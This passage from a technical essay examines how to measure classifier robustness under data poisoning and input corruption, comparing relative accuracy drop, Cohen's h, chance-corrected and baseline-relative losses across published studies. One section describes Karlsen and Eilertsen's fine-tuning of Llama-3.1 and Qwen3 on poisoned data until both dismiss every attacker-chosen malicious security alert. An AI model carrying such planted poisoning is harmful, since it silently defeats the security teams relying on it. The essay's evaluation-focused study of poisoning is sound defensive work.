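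Cohen's h, however, can rank models differently from R. It is −0.038 for the fall from 80% to 75% and −0.032 for the fall from 60% to 55%, so it rates the first model as worse, although R rates the second as worse. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a loss of 5 points counts for more at 80% than at 60%. Ackerman and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.995 between the two measures, but only for a starting score of 1, where C is the same in every comparison and both measures depend only on P. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the measures agree when models have different clean accuracies, which is the comparison R was meant for.

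Cohen's h is also harder to interpret. An R of 6.25% means the model lost one in sixteen of its right answers, whereas −0.038 has no such direct interpretation. Ackerman and colleagues consider it an advantage that the statistic has rules of thumb for small, medium and large differences. The usual threshold for a small difference is 0.2, or about 0.064 after dividing by π. Both 5-point falls are below that threshold, though a security team might consider one more wrong answer in every 20 at least a small change.

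The asymmetry is usually a minor problem for poisoning. Attackers who want to lower accuracy seldom raise it much, and small rises and falls of the same size give values of R with nearly the same magnitude. For example, a fall from 92% to 90% gives an R of 2.2%, and a rise from 90% to 92% gives −2.2%. The asymmetry matters more when the clean model has low accuracy.

A more serious defect for comparing poisoned models is that a model can get a perfect R by learning nothing. A spam filter that labels every message legitimate ignores its training data, so poisoning that data can't change its accuracy. On a test set that is half spam, it scores 50% before and after the attack, so R and Cohen's h are both zero. *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* makes this point with a classifier whose relative loss is zero and which therefore ranks above another that loses very little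 accuracy.

Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, proposed a correction, the Equalized Loss of Accuracy (ELA). It divides the error after the noise by the accuracy before it:

$$\text{ELA} = \frac{1 - P}{C} = R + \frac{1 - C}{C}.$$

The added term is large when clean accuracy is low. Lower scores are better, and the filter that calls everything legitimate now scores 100%, against 31.6% for model X (95% to 70%) and 22.7% for model Y (88% to 80%). But ELA again mixes a model's resistance with its starting accuracy, which is the problem R was supposed to solve. It can also produce odd rankings. A model that falls from 95% to 10% has an ELA of 94.7%, slightly better than the filter's 100%, even though the filter is right five times as often. Another remedy is to subtract the chance level from both accuracies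 before dividing, which would leave the filter with no score (0/0).

Reporting C next to R is simpler than either remedy. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 50% on a two-class task will not mistake a relative drop of zero for robustness.

### A share of accuracy or a share of error

A relative change can start from either a model's accuracy or its error rate. The relative drop in accuracy divides D by C, and the relative rise in error divides D by 1 − C. A fall from 99% to 97% accuracy is a relative drop of about 2%, but it triples the errors, from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. A fall from 80% to 76% is a larger relative drop, 5%, but it raises the errors by only a fifth, from 20 in 100 to 24 in 100.

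| Change in accuracy | D (points) | R | Relative rise in error | Cohen's h, divided by π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 75% | 5 | 6.25% | 25% | −0.038 |
| 60% → 55% | 5 | 8.33% | 12.5% | −0.032 |
| 99% → 97% | 2 | 2.0% | 200% | −0.047 |
| 80% → 76% | 4 | 5.0% | 20% | −0.031 |

Samsami and colleagues use the first two rows to argue for R. They say that the same loss of 5 points should be perceived differently for the two models. The error column also shows a difference, but in the opposite direction. R is larger for the weaker model, while errors rose more for the stronger model, by a quarter compared with an eighth. So the example shows that equal drops in points can hide a difference, but it doesn't establish which model was hurt more.

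The more useful ratio depends on what the accuracy is for. A team that investigates every misfiled email has three times as much work after accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, and its staffing may depend on that multiple. The people who receive the email get 2 more mistakes per 100 messages, compared with 4 more when accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. For them, the drop in percentage points describes the harm better than either ratio.

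Cohen's h has an advantage here because its size is the same whether it is calculated from accuracies or errors, and only the sign changes. Its ranking of the four falls in the table matches that of the error column, except that the fall from 60% to 55% comes out slightly worse than the fall from 80% to 76%, which is also the order R gives.

Real poisoning results can differ just as sharply. The next table uses the errors that Suya and colleagues measured for a linear SVM under the strongest of several attacks. Each MNIST dataset contains images of two handwritten digits for the classifier to tell apart. The last two columns were calculated from the published errors by division.

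| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error (points) | R | Poisoned error as a multiple of clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.7% | 10 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 2.4% | 3 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 6.9% | 2.5 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 4.1% | 1.15 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 32.9% | 12 |

Measured by R, the model for the digits 6 and 9 resisted poisoning much better than the one for 4 and 9. Measured by the poisoned error as a multiple of the clean error, it did four times worse than the 4-and-9 model and came close to the Enron spam filter, which lost a third of its accuracy. Suya and colleagues, like earlier work, judge vulnerability by the rise in error in percentage points, and they classify the 6-and-9 dataset as robust. They add that the ratio of the increased error to the initial error might matter more in security-critical applications, but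 leave this to future work.

The error ratio is sensitive to rounding when the clean model is very accurate. A clean error reported as 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, so the tenfold rise could be anywhere from about ninefold to twelvefold, while R hardly changes. If the clean model makes no errors, the relative rise in error is undefined, just as R is undefined if the clean model gets no answers right.

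## When the two measures rank models differently

Post-attack accuracy and relative drop can rank two models differently only if the models have different clean accuracies. In that case, the model with the higher post-attack accuracy may also have lost a larger share of its clean accuracy. If the clean accuracies are equal, the model with the higher post-attack accuracy must have lost the smaller share, so both measures rank the models the same way.

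### The conditions for a reversal

Suppose model A has a higher post-attack accuracy than model B, so that $P_A/P_B > 1$. Since R = 1 − P/C, A also has the larger relative drop if it kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy:

$$\frac{P_A}{C_A} < \frac{P_B}{C_B}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{P_A}{P_B} < \frac{C_A}{C_B}.$$

P and R therefore disagree, with A ahead on P and behind on R, exactly when

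$$1 < \frac{P_A}{P_B} < \frac{C_A}{C_B}.$$

This means A is the more accurate model both before and after the attack, but its lead, measured as a ratio, has shrunk. A model that is less accurate than another before the attack but more accurate afterwards does better on both measures. In the Birmingham label-flipping study, for example, this was true of k-nearest neighbours with k = 15 compared with k = 3 on all four datasets.

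The drop in points (D) can disagree with R in a similar way. Since R = D/C, A loses more points than B but a smaller share of its accuracy exactly when

$$1 < \frac{D_A}{D_B} < \frac{C_A}{C_B},$$

provided that both models lose some accuracy. A fall from 95% to 60% and a fall from 30% to 0% meet this condition. The ratio of the drops is 35/30, or 1.17, and the ratio of the clean accuracies is 95/30, or 3.17.

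The invented model Y, which falls from 88% to 80%, shows how wide the zone of disagreement can be. Compare it with a model Z that has a clean accuracy of 95%. Which of the two looks better depends on Z's accuracy after the attack:

| Z's post-attack accuracy | Better by P | Better by D | Better by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | Y | Y | Y |
| 80% to 86.4% | Z | Y | Y |
| 86.4% to 87% | Z | Y | Z |
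| Above 87% | Z | Z | Z |

The 86.4% boundary is 80 × 95/88, the final accuracy at which Z's relative drop would equal Y's. If Z ends at 84%, it is more accurate than Y but has a larger relative drop (11.6% versus 9.1%). Model X, which also starts at 95% but ends at 70%, falls in the top row, so all three measures rank it below Y.

In this table, R always agrees with P or D about which model is more robust, and this is true in general when both models lose accuracy. If A has the higher P and the larger R, it must also have the higher C. Its drop in points is R times C, so that is larger too, and D agrees with R. If instead A loses more points but a smaller share of its clean accuracy, it keeps a larger share of a higher C, so its P is higher and P agrees with R. This agreement adds no evidence for R, because all three measures are calculated from the same two accuracies.

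Reversals also occur with real poisoned models. In Khan and Abusaqer's label-flipping results on MNIST, logistic regression had 1.072 times the clean accuracy of the SVM. At 5% poisoning, its post-attack accuracy was 1.079 times the SVM's, so it was ahead on both measures. The ratio was 1.068 at 10% poisoning and 1.050 at 20%. Both ratios are between 1 and 1.072, so logistic regression was still more accurate but had lost a larger share of its clean accuracy. Its relative drop was 4.6% at 10% poisoning and 7.8% at 20%, compared with 4.2% and 5.9% for the SVM. The difference in relative drop at 10% is too small to trust from a single random seed.

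### Steady or accurate

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use two hypothetical models to show how the measures can disagree. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The other's falls from 90% to 76%, a larger drop that still leaves it more accurate. The study tests classifiers on different photographs rather than poisoning their training data, but the arithmetic is the same.

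| | C | P | D (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 80% | 75% | 5 | 6.3% |
| Strong model | 90% | 76% | 14 | 15.6% |

The ratio of the post-attack accuracies is 76/75, or 1.013, and the ratio of the clean accuracies is 90/80, or 1.125. The two models therefore meet the condition for a reversal. The strong model is better by P, and the steady model is better by R and D.

Taori and colleagues call the steady model more robust, even though it is right less often on the new photographs, because accuracy on the standard test set is a confounder. A model may do well under difficult conditions only because it does well under all conditions. Across the 204 image classifiers they tested, higher standard accuracy usually brought higher accuracy on the new photographs too. In many cases, a training technique had simply made the model more accurate overall, though papers often present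 such techniques as improving robustness because they raise accuracy on a hard test set.

The same confusion could arise with poisoning. If researchers test a defence on a newer and better network than the one used for comparison, P may rise even if the defence does nothing.

A user can reasonably reply that the strong model is right more often in both conditions, so its expected accuracy is higher whatever the probability of an attack. Switching to the steady model would mean 10 more wrong answers per 100 in normal conditions and one more in bad conditions. The steady model is "more robust" in that its accuracy dropped less, but that doesn't help someone who needs right answers.

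In replying this way, the user assumes that the test was as harsh as the conditions the model will meet. After both drops, the strong model leads by only one point. If harsher conditions multiplied both drops by the same factor k, the models would score 80 − 5k and 90 − 14k, and the steady model would be ahead once k exceeded 10/9, which means an attack about 11% more damaging than the tested one. A user who expects a stronger attack than the evaluators tried could therefore use R and D as a warning.

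But drops don't always grow in proportion. When Khan and Abusaqer raised the poisoning rate from 5% to 20% on MNIST, logistic regression's drop nearly tripled, from 2.40 to 7.05 points, while the SVM's grew by a factor of 1.8, from 2.75 to 4.95, so the SVM no longer had the larger drop. Measuring P under the stronger attack is more reliable than extrapolating from a weaker one.

Taori and colleagues accept that losing little accuracy isn't enough to make a model useful. Their main measure, effective robustness, compares a model's accuracy on the new photographs with what its standard accuracy would predict. They point out that a technique could improve this score while lowering both accuracies, which would help nobody. They therefore also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the new photographs with the technique minus the accuracy without it. The name can mislead, because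 this measure is a difference between two values of P, not R.

The problem they describe does occur in one of their tests, which counts a model as right only if it correctly classifies the hardest of several similar video frames. Models trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) held up better than expected from their standard accuracy. But for one common network, ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by 8.5 points on average, so users would have been better off with the ordinary version.

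### Two poisoned models with the same accuracy

In an extreme case from one poisoning study, P is the same for both models but R differs widely. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) two open-weight language models to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. They trained one version of each model on clean alerts and another on poisoned data, then measured accuracy on a validation set. They also tested both versions on a separate set of malicious alerts of the kind the attacker wanted the models to dismiss. The drops in this table are calculated from the published accuracies.

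| Model | C | P | D (points) | R | Attacker's alerts misclassified, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96% | 82.7% | 13.3 | 13.9% | 20% → 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 82.7% | 3.3 | 3.8% | 71% → 100% |

The models tie on P, but Qwen3 looks more than three times as resistant on R. When two models have equal P, the one with lower clean accuracy always looks more robust by R. Qwen3 lost less accuracy because it started closer to the level both models fell to. A security team choosing between the two poisoned models would have no reason to prefer Qwen3 based on these figures.

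In the last column, both poisoned models called every one of the attacker's alerts benign, so it gives no evidence that Qwen3 resisted the attack either. Accuracy on those alerts fell from 80% to 0% for Llama-3.1 and from 29% to 0% for Qwen3. P is zero and R is 100% for both. Only D differs, at 80 points for Llama-3.1 and 29 points for Qwen3, and the whole difference comes from the clean models' accuracy.

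The 82.7% accuracy may be less reassuring than it looks, because 850 of the 1,000 alerts in the clean dataset are benign. A model that labelled every alert benign would score about 85% without detecting anything. Karlsen and Eilertsen describe the poisoned models' accuracy as a 4.5-fold improvement over the models before fine-tuning, which scored 18.0% and 17.3%. But those models had labelled all the attacker's alerts malicious, and if they did much the same with ordinary alerts, they would score badly on any mostly benign set.

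It is also unclear which alerts the 82.7% was measured on. The clean dataset's test portion has 100 alerts, so any accuracy measured on it must be a whole-number percentage. The poisoned dataset's test portion has 110, and 91 correct answers out of 110 is 82.7%. If the poisoned models were tested on those 110 alerts, C and P come from different test sets, and the test labels probably included some of the attacker's false ones.

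The untuned Qwen3's score of 17.3% matches 19 out of 110, and 19 is 110 minus 91. One possible explanation is that 19 of the 110 alerts were labelled "malicious", the untuned Qwen3 called every alert malicious, and both poisoned models called every alert benign. That would also explain why two different models got identical scores. The published percentages can't confirm this, but a count of the ordinary malicious alerts each poisoned model caught would show whether it is right. If it is, a model with an R of 3.8% had stopped detecting malicious alerts altogether.

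### ImageNet-C and its "relative" score

This kind of disagreement became prominent in image recognition with ImageNet-C, an older benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It contains test photographs damaged by 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The networks were trained on clean data, so this again tests corrupted inputs, and the findings may not apply to poisoning.

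Some corruptions are harder than others. To put them on a common scale, the benchmark divides each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For network f and corruption type c, with $E_{s,c}$ as the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The mCE corresponds to P, since it depends on how often the network is wrong on damaged images and not on its clean accuracy.

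Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that a network with a low clean error could have a better mCE than one that "degrades more gracefully", which is the reversal described above. They therefore added a second score, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

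Over the several years of progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE worsened from 100 to 105.0. Some networks in between had even worse relative mCE, such as VGG-11 at 123.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement on damaged images came mostly from higher overall accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

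The relative mCE divides a network's drop in accuracy by AlexNet's drop, whereas R divides it by the network's own clean accuracy, so the relative mCE is a rescaled version of D. For example, under Gaussian noise, which adds random speckle to a photograph, AlexNet's error averaged 88.6%, which is 45.1 points above its clean error. ResNet-50's error was 80% of AlexNet's, or about 70.9%, which is 47.0 points above its own clean error. ResNet-50's relative score is therefore 47.0/45.1, or 104%.

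R gives a different result. The next table uses accuracies averaged over all 15 corruption types, calculated from the published errors.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged images | D (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | about 21% | about 35 | about 63% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | about 39% | about 37 | about 49% |

ResNet-50 lost slightly more points than AlexNet but a much smaller share of its clean accuracy. Its drop was about 1.05 times AlexNet's and its clean accuracy was 1.35 times AlexNet's, so the pair meets the condition for D and R to disagree. Robustness had improved considerably when measured by R, but had worsened when measured by the multiple of clean error, because AlexNet's error rose by a factor of 1.8 and ResNet-50's by 2.6. The finding that robustness had stalled therefore depended on choosing D over other reasonable measures.

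The stall didn't last. In the same paper, DenseNet-121 had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but did better on damaged images by both measures, with an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8. The larger ResNeXt-101 lowered these to 62.2 and 80.1. The choice between the two measures matters much less when both improve together, as they did here.

### Separate numbers for separate questions

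A more recent benchmark avoids choosing one measure. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, tested models that predict future measurements from past sensor readings. Their SensorFault-Bench uses four datasets: air pollution in Beijing, power from a wind turbine, readings from an electricity transformer (ETTh1) and traffic on freeways around San Francisco. It simulates eight faults in the readings given to the model:

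- four that change recorded values (drift, weakened signals, noise and spikes)
- two that distort timing by stretching or compressing part of the record
- two that remove information (a sensor stuck at one value and a gap in all readings).

The faults affect the inputs but not the training data, so this is another test that doesn't involve poisoning. The performance measure is also an error, the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower values are better, and there is no upper limit.

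For each model, Windmann and colleagues report the clean error and the error under the fault that harms that model most. They also report the second error divided by the first, which they call worst-scenario degradation. A degradation of 1.2 means the worst fault raised the error by 20%. The clean error corresponds to C, and the error under the worst fault corresponds to P. Degradation corresponds to the poisoned error divided by the clean error, so it measures relative loss but isn't the same as R.

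The best of the seven models depended on the measure:

| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest degradation | Lowest fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU | TSMixer | GRU |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN | GRU | GRU |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST | GRU | DLinear |
| Traffic | PatchTST | DLinear | ModernTCN |

On ETTh1 and Traffic, each measure had a different winner. The wind turbine data was the only dataset where the same model won on both degradation and fault-time error. All 12 winners stayed the same when Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two other random seeds, so these disagreements weren't an accident of one training run.

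A model can forecast poorly even if faults barely increase its error. On ETTh1, GRU's worst sensor fault raised its error by only 6.4%, the smallest rise of any model. But its error with working sensors was already 0.664, while four other models had errors between 0.548 and 0.566 even under their own worst faults.

Windmann and colleagues give a similar example from Traffic. SeasonalNaive, which repeats the previous day's readings, had a degradation of 1.210, while PatchTST, a neural network, had 1.676. But PatchTST's error during faults was 0.759, about half of SeasonalNaive's 1.537 and well below SeasonalNaive's clean error of 1.270. SeasonalNaive degraded less because its forecasts were already inaccurate without faults.

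The same problem can lead a developer who looks only at degradation to reject a useful improvement. Reversible instance normalization, one of the methods tested, rescales each stretch of input before it enters the model and reverses the scaling in the forecast. Applied to GRU on ETTh1, it cut clean error from 0.664 to 0.523 and fault-time error from 0.707 to 0.667. Degradation rose from 1.064 to 1.273 because clean error fell by more. All three random seeds showed this pattern.

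Clean error alone can be just as misleading. On the Beijing data, three training runs of PatchTST had almost the same clean error, between 0.330 and 0.338. Under their worst faults, two of them had errors of 0.445 and 0.465, and the third had 1.154. The configuration selected in the third run was very sensitive to spikes.

Windmann and colleagues use clean error to compare forecasts when the sensors work. They use fault-time error to compare how large the errors get when the sensors are faulty, though it reflects both sensitivity to faults and ordinary accuracy. They use degradation to compare sensitivity between models whose clean errors differ, but it doesn't show how large the errors are. For deployment, they prioritize fault-time error and read it together with the other two. C, P and R can be used in the same way when the classifiers are poisoned.

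Each model's fault-time error is measured under the fault that harms that model most, so one model's error may come from noise and another's from a stuck sensor. These figures suit an operator who wants to know each model's worst case, but someone worried about a particular fault needs to compare errors under that fault. Likewise, a table that gives each classifier's P under its own worst poisoning attack doesn't show which classifier would do best against any particular attack.

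### Scores that merge both measures

Some researchers prefer to combine accuracy and loss in a single score, so that there is only one ranking. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, did this for models that answer questions about charts. They damaged the charts with blur, stains and other defects, and the questions with typos and substituted words, at three levels of difficulty. These too are changes to inputs. They objected to earlier metrics that treat equal drops as equivalent even when the models' clean accuracies differ. For a single level of damage, and in the notation used here, their score is

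$$S = 1 - \frac{1 - P}{\left(\frac{P}{C}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{C}}.$$

The numerator is the error rate on damaged input, and the denominator contains P/C, the share of clean accuracy that the model kept. The full version averages this ratio over the levels, and higher scores are better.

The steady model falls from 80% to 75%, so its S is 1 − 0.25/(0.9375² + 1.25), or 0.883. The strong model falls from 90% to 76%, so its S is 1 − 0.24/(0.8444² + 1.111), or 0.868. The merged score therefore ranks the steady model higher, as R does, although the strong model is more accurate in both conditions.

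The weighting behind this result is easier to see after multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by C²:

$$S = 1 - (1 - P)\,\frac{C^2}{C + P^2}.$$

For any fixed P below 100%, the last fraction grows as C grows, so S falls. Of two models that are equally accurate on damaged charts, the one that is worse on clean charts always gets the higher score. Some other cases show how far this goes:

| Accuracy, clean → damaged | R | Merged score S |
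|---|---|---|
| 80% → 75% (steady model) | 6.3% | 0.883 |
| 90% → 76% (strong model) | 15.6% | 0.868 |
| 77% → 74% | 3.9% | 0.883 |
| 50% → 50% | 0% | 0.833 |
| 60% → 50% | 16.7% | 0.788 |
| 40% → 33% | 17.5% | 0.789 |
| 10% → 0% | 100% | 0.900 |

A model that falls from 77% to 74% gets the same score as the steady model, despite being less accurate before and after. Near these values, a loss of about three points of clean accuracy offsets a loss of one point on damaged charts in the score. Someone choosing a model would not accept that trade-off, which is not obvious from the formula.

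Moured and colleagues use the drops in accuracy from 60% to 50% and from 40% to 33% as an example of two models with equal robustness. On damaged charts, the first model is right half the time and the second a third of the time.

The last row is stranger because the formula doesn't match Moured and colleagues' description of the score, which they say runs from 0 for complete failure to 1 for no degradation. If P is zero, S equals 1 − C, so a model that falls from 10% to 0% scores 0.900, higher than every other model in the table. A model that loses no accuracy scores below 1 unless its accuracy is 0% or 100%. The model that stays at 50% scores 0.833, less than the steady model, even though the steady model lost accuracy.

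These problems affect the published ranking as well as extreme cases. TinyChart, a model built for charts, answered 83.6% of questions correctly on clean charts, and UReader, a model for documents in general, answered 59.3%. TinyChart was also more accurate at all three levels of damage to charts and all three levels of damage to questions, averaging about 58% across the six conditions compared with about 45% for UReader. But UReader has the higher merged score, 75.5 out of 100 compared with 73.5, because its relative drop was smaller, about 24% compared with 31%.

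Another merged score, the Equalized Loss of Accuracy, (1 − P)/C, ranks the steady and strong models the other way. It gives 31.3% for the steady model and 26.7% for the strong one, and lower is better. So merging the measures doesn't remove the disagreement between them, because the ranking then depends on the choice of formula, and two reasonable-looking formulas can give opposite rankings.

A merged score is easier to defend when its weight has a meaning that readers can dispute. Expected accuracy also combines C and P, but its weight is the probability of an attack, so an organisation that thinks attacks are rarer than the evaluator assumed can change the weight and recalculate. The CHAOS formula has no comparable quantity to adjust. Moured and colleagues do print the clean and damaged accuracies beside each score, so readers can see that TinyChart was more accurate than UReader in every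 condition.

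## Choosing what the loss is measured against

The relative drop divides lost accuracy by clean accuracy, which assumes that a ruined model would score zero. Most score higher because guessing gets some answers right. Zero is also a poor reference for someone who could have used a different model, or who gave up some accuracy in exchange for a defence. Changing the baseline can turn a small relative loss into a large one, even if C and P stay the same.

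### Accuracy above chance

The chance level, g, is the accuracy expected from guessing. With k equally common classes it is 1/k, so 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. The chance-corrected drop divides the lost points by only the part of clean accuracy that lies above g:

$$R_g = \frac{C - P}{C - g}.$$

A fall from 90% to 70% has an R of 22.2% on any task, but the chance-corrected drop depends on how many classes there are:

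| Equally common classes | g | R | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 22.2% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The correction has a simple interpretation if a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Let s be the share of test items it knows. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)g, which gives

$$s = \frac{\text{accuracy} - g}{1 - g}.$$

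Suppose a model answers a share s of the items correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. With two classes, 90% accuracy corresponds to s = 80% and 70% accuracy to s = 40%, so an attack that lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% halves s. With ten classes, the same accuracies correspond to s = 88.9% and 66.7%, so the attack reduces s by a quarter. The relative loss in s always equals $R_g$, because the factor 1 − g cancels. Real classifiers don't divide their answers so neatly into guesses and non-guesses, but the calculation shows why 70% is a much worse result on a two-class task than on a ten-class one.

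Correcting for chance matters most when comparing tasks with different numbers of classes. In Khan and Abusaqer's label-flipping test on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, the SVM fell from 76.65% to 70.65%. In the Birmingham study, k-nearest neighbours with k = 15 fell from 80.71% to 74.62% on UNSW-NB15, which has two classes. The relative drops are nearly equal, at 7.8% and 7.5%, but the chance-corrected drops are 9.0% for the SVM and, if the two UNSW-NB15 classes are equally common, 19.8% for k-nearest neighbours.

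Correcting for chance can also reverse a ranking within one task. For example, if one model falls from 95% to 80% on a balanced two-class task and another falls from 70% to 60%, R is slightly smaller for the second model (14.3% against 15.8%), but that model lost half of its above-chance accuracy, while the first lost a third. The correction multiplies R by C/(C − g), which is larger for a weaker model and grows without limit as clean accuracy approaches chance. On a two-class task, a model that falls from 52% to 51% has a chance-corrected drop of 50%, which changed results on a handful of test items could produce.

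### Guessing when the classes are unequal

If one class is much more common than the others, there is more than one way to guess. On Karlsen and Eilertsen's mostly benign security alerts, always answering "benign" would score 85%, but flipping a coin would score 50%, and guessing "benign" at random 85% of the time would score 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. The choice among these changes the result for their two poisoned models:

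| Way of guessing | g | Llama-3.1 8B (96% → 82.7%) | Qwen3 4B (86% → 82.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 28.9% | 9.2% |
| "Benign" 85% of the time | 74.5% | 61.9% | 28.7% |
| Always "benign" | 85% | 121% | 330% |

Qwen3 looks more resistant in the top two rows and much less resistant in the bottom one. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the clean and poisoned accuracies may come from different test sets. Still, the bottom row shows that Qwen3 was only one point better than a rule that ignores the alert before any poisoning, so it had almost no advantage over that rule to lose. R does not show this.

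Always choosing the most common class is usually the best baseline of the three, since no other strategy that ignores the input scores higher. An evaluator who has the accuracy for each class can avoid choosing a baseline by using balanced accuracy, the equally weighted average of those accuracies. Its chance level is 1/k for k classes, however common each class is, so with two classes a model that labels every alert benign scores 50%.

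### Below chance

A chance-corrected drop above 100% means that the poisoned model does worse than guessing. An attack that only destroys information, such as giving every training example a random label, generally lowers accuracy no further than chance. An attacker who teaches the model something false can push accuracy below that. If the attacker reverses every label in a two-class training set, a learner that would have reached 90% accuracy should reach about 10% on the untouched test set. R is then 88.9% and the chance-corrected drop is 200%.

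In a real test by Wang and colleagues, an undefended movie-review model's accuracy fell from 92.09% to 6.32% when an attacker reworded the reviews. This was an attack on inputs rather than poisoning. With g at 50%, the model's chance-corrected drop is 204%.

The largest possible value is C/(C − g), which a model reaches when it gets everything wrong. Capping the figure at 100% would hide the difference between a model that has become useless and one that is systematically misleading, such as a spam filter with 10% accuracy that loses nearly all of its user's legitimate mail.

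### What the user could have had instead

Guessing is the simplest alternative to a model, but users would seldom choose it. Suppose a company has a small set of trusted training data and adds a large amount of data from the web. The trusted data alone would give a model with 84% accuracy. With the web data, the company gets model Y, which reaches 88% if that data is clean and 80% if it is poisoned. Model Y's relative drop is only 9.1%, but the attack removed 8 points of accuracy, twice the 4 points that the web data was supposed to add.

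If A is the accuracy of the alternative, the share of the gain lost is

$$L = \frac{C - P}{C - A}.$$

This is the chance-corrected drop with A in place of g. A value above 100% again means that the poisoned model is worse than the baseline, which here means the company would have been better off without the web data.

L also has a direct use in deciding whether to take the risk. With q again as the probability of poisoning, the expected accuracy with the web data exceeds A only when

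$$q < \frac{C - A}{C - P} = \frac{1}{L}.$$

For model Y, L is 200%, so the web data is worth using only if the chance of poisoning is below one half. If L is below 100%, the web data improves accuracy even when an attack is certain. The calculation assumes that the attack can't affect the alternative, which is reasonable for a model trained only on trusted data.

### A search that barely loses accuracy

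Neural architecture search (NAS) shows how much this baseline can matter. NAS automates the design of a neural network's architecture, which is the set of operations the network performs and how they connect. It uses data to look for a good architecture among a set of possible ones, called the search space. Developers then train the chosen network in the usual way. An attacker who poisons the search data may therefore cause NAS to choose a worse architecture.

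In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four NAS algorithms against four poisoning attacks, including one they designed for the purpose. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Accuracy fell only marginally, even with large amounts of poison, so the algorithms would look very robust by R or D. But people use NAS to gain a few percentage points at most, and the attacks could remove a substantial part of that gain.

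The obvious alternative to a search is to pick a design at random from the same search space. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, used this baseline to compare eight search methods on five image datasets, without any poisoning. For each method, they ran eight searches and also drew eight designs at random, and they trained all 16 networks in the same way. They then calculated the relative improvement,

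$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_m - \text{Acc}_r}{\text{Acc}_r},$$

where $\text{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the networks found by the search and $\text{Acc}_r$ is the average for the random ones.

The improvements were small. On CIFAR-10 they ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%, and the largest on any dataset was 2.87%. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the search did worse than random selection. In those cases there was no gain for an attacker to remove, so L has no sensible meaning.

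DARTS, a widely used search method, had a relative improvement of 0.32% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from its search space, and their average accuracy was 97.03%. An improvement of 0.32% on that average is about 0.31 points, which would put the searched network at 97.34%. Suppose, as an invented attack, that poisoning lowers this to 96.94%. The results then depend heavily on the baseline:

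| Baseline | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero accuracy (R) | 0.40/97.34 | 0.4% |
| Chance, with ten classes | 0.40/87.34 | 0.5% |
| Average random design | 0.40/0.31 | 129% |

The network still classifies almost 97% of the photographs correctly, and most users wouldn't notice the difference. But the poisoned search has produced a design slightly worse than an average random one, so the time spent on the search was wasted.

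A small denominator makes L sensitive to chance variation. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs twice with different random seeds, a design's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. A change of 0.13 points in the poisoned accuracy alone would move L from 129% to either 87% or 171%, and at 87% the search would still have had some benefit.

The alternative also has to receive the same training. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found a gap of more than 3 points between the simplest and most elaborate ways of training random designs from the DARTS search space. The largest improvement from any search on that dataset was 0.69 points. If an evaluator gave the random designs training that left them 3 points lower, the apparent gain from DARTS would be 3.31 points, and the same invented attack would seem to remove only 12% of it, because most of the gain would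 come from the training, which the attack on the search didn't affect.

For the same reason, an evaluator has to decide which stage to test, since poison can affect the search, the final training or both. Training the chosen design on clean data shows how much the attack harmed the search alone, while training it on the poisoned data shows what a victim would get if the attacker controlled the whole process.

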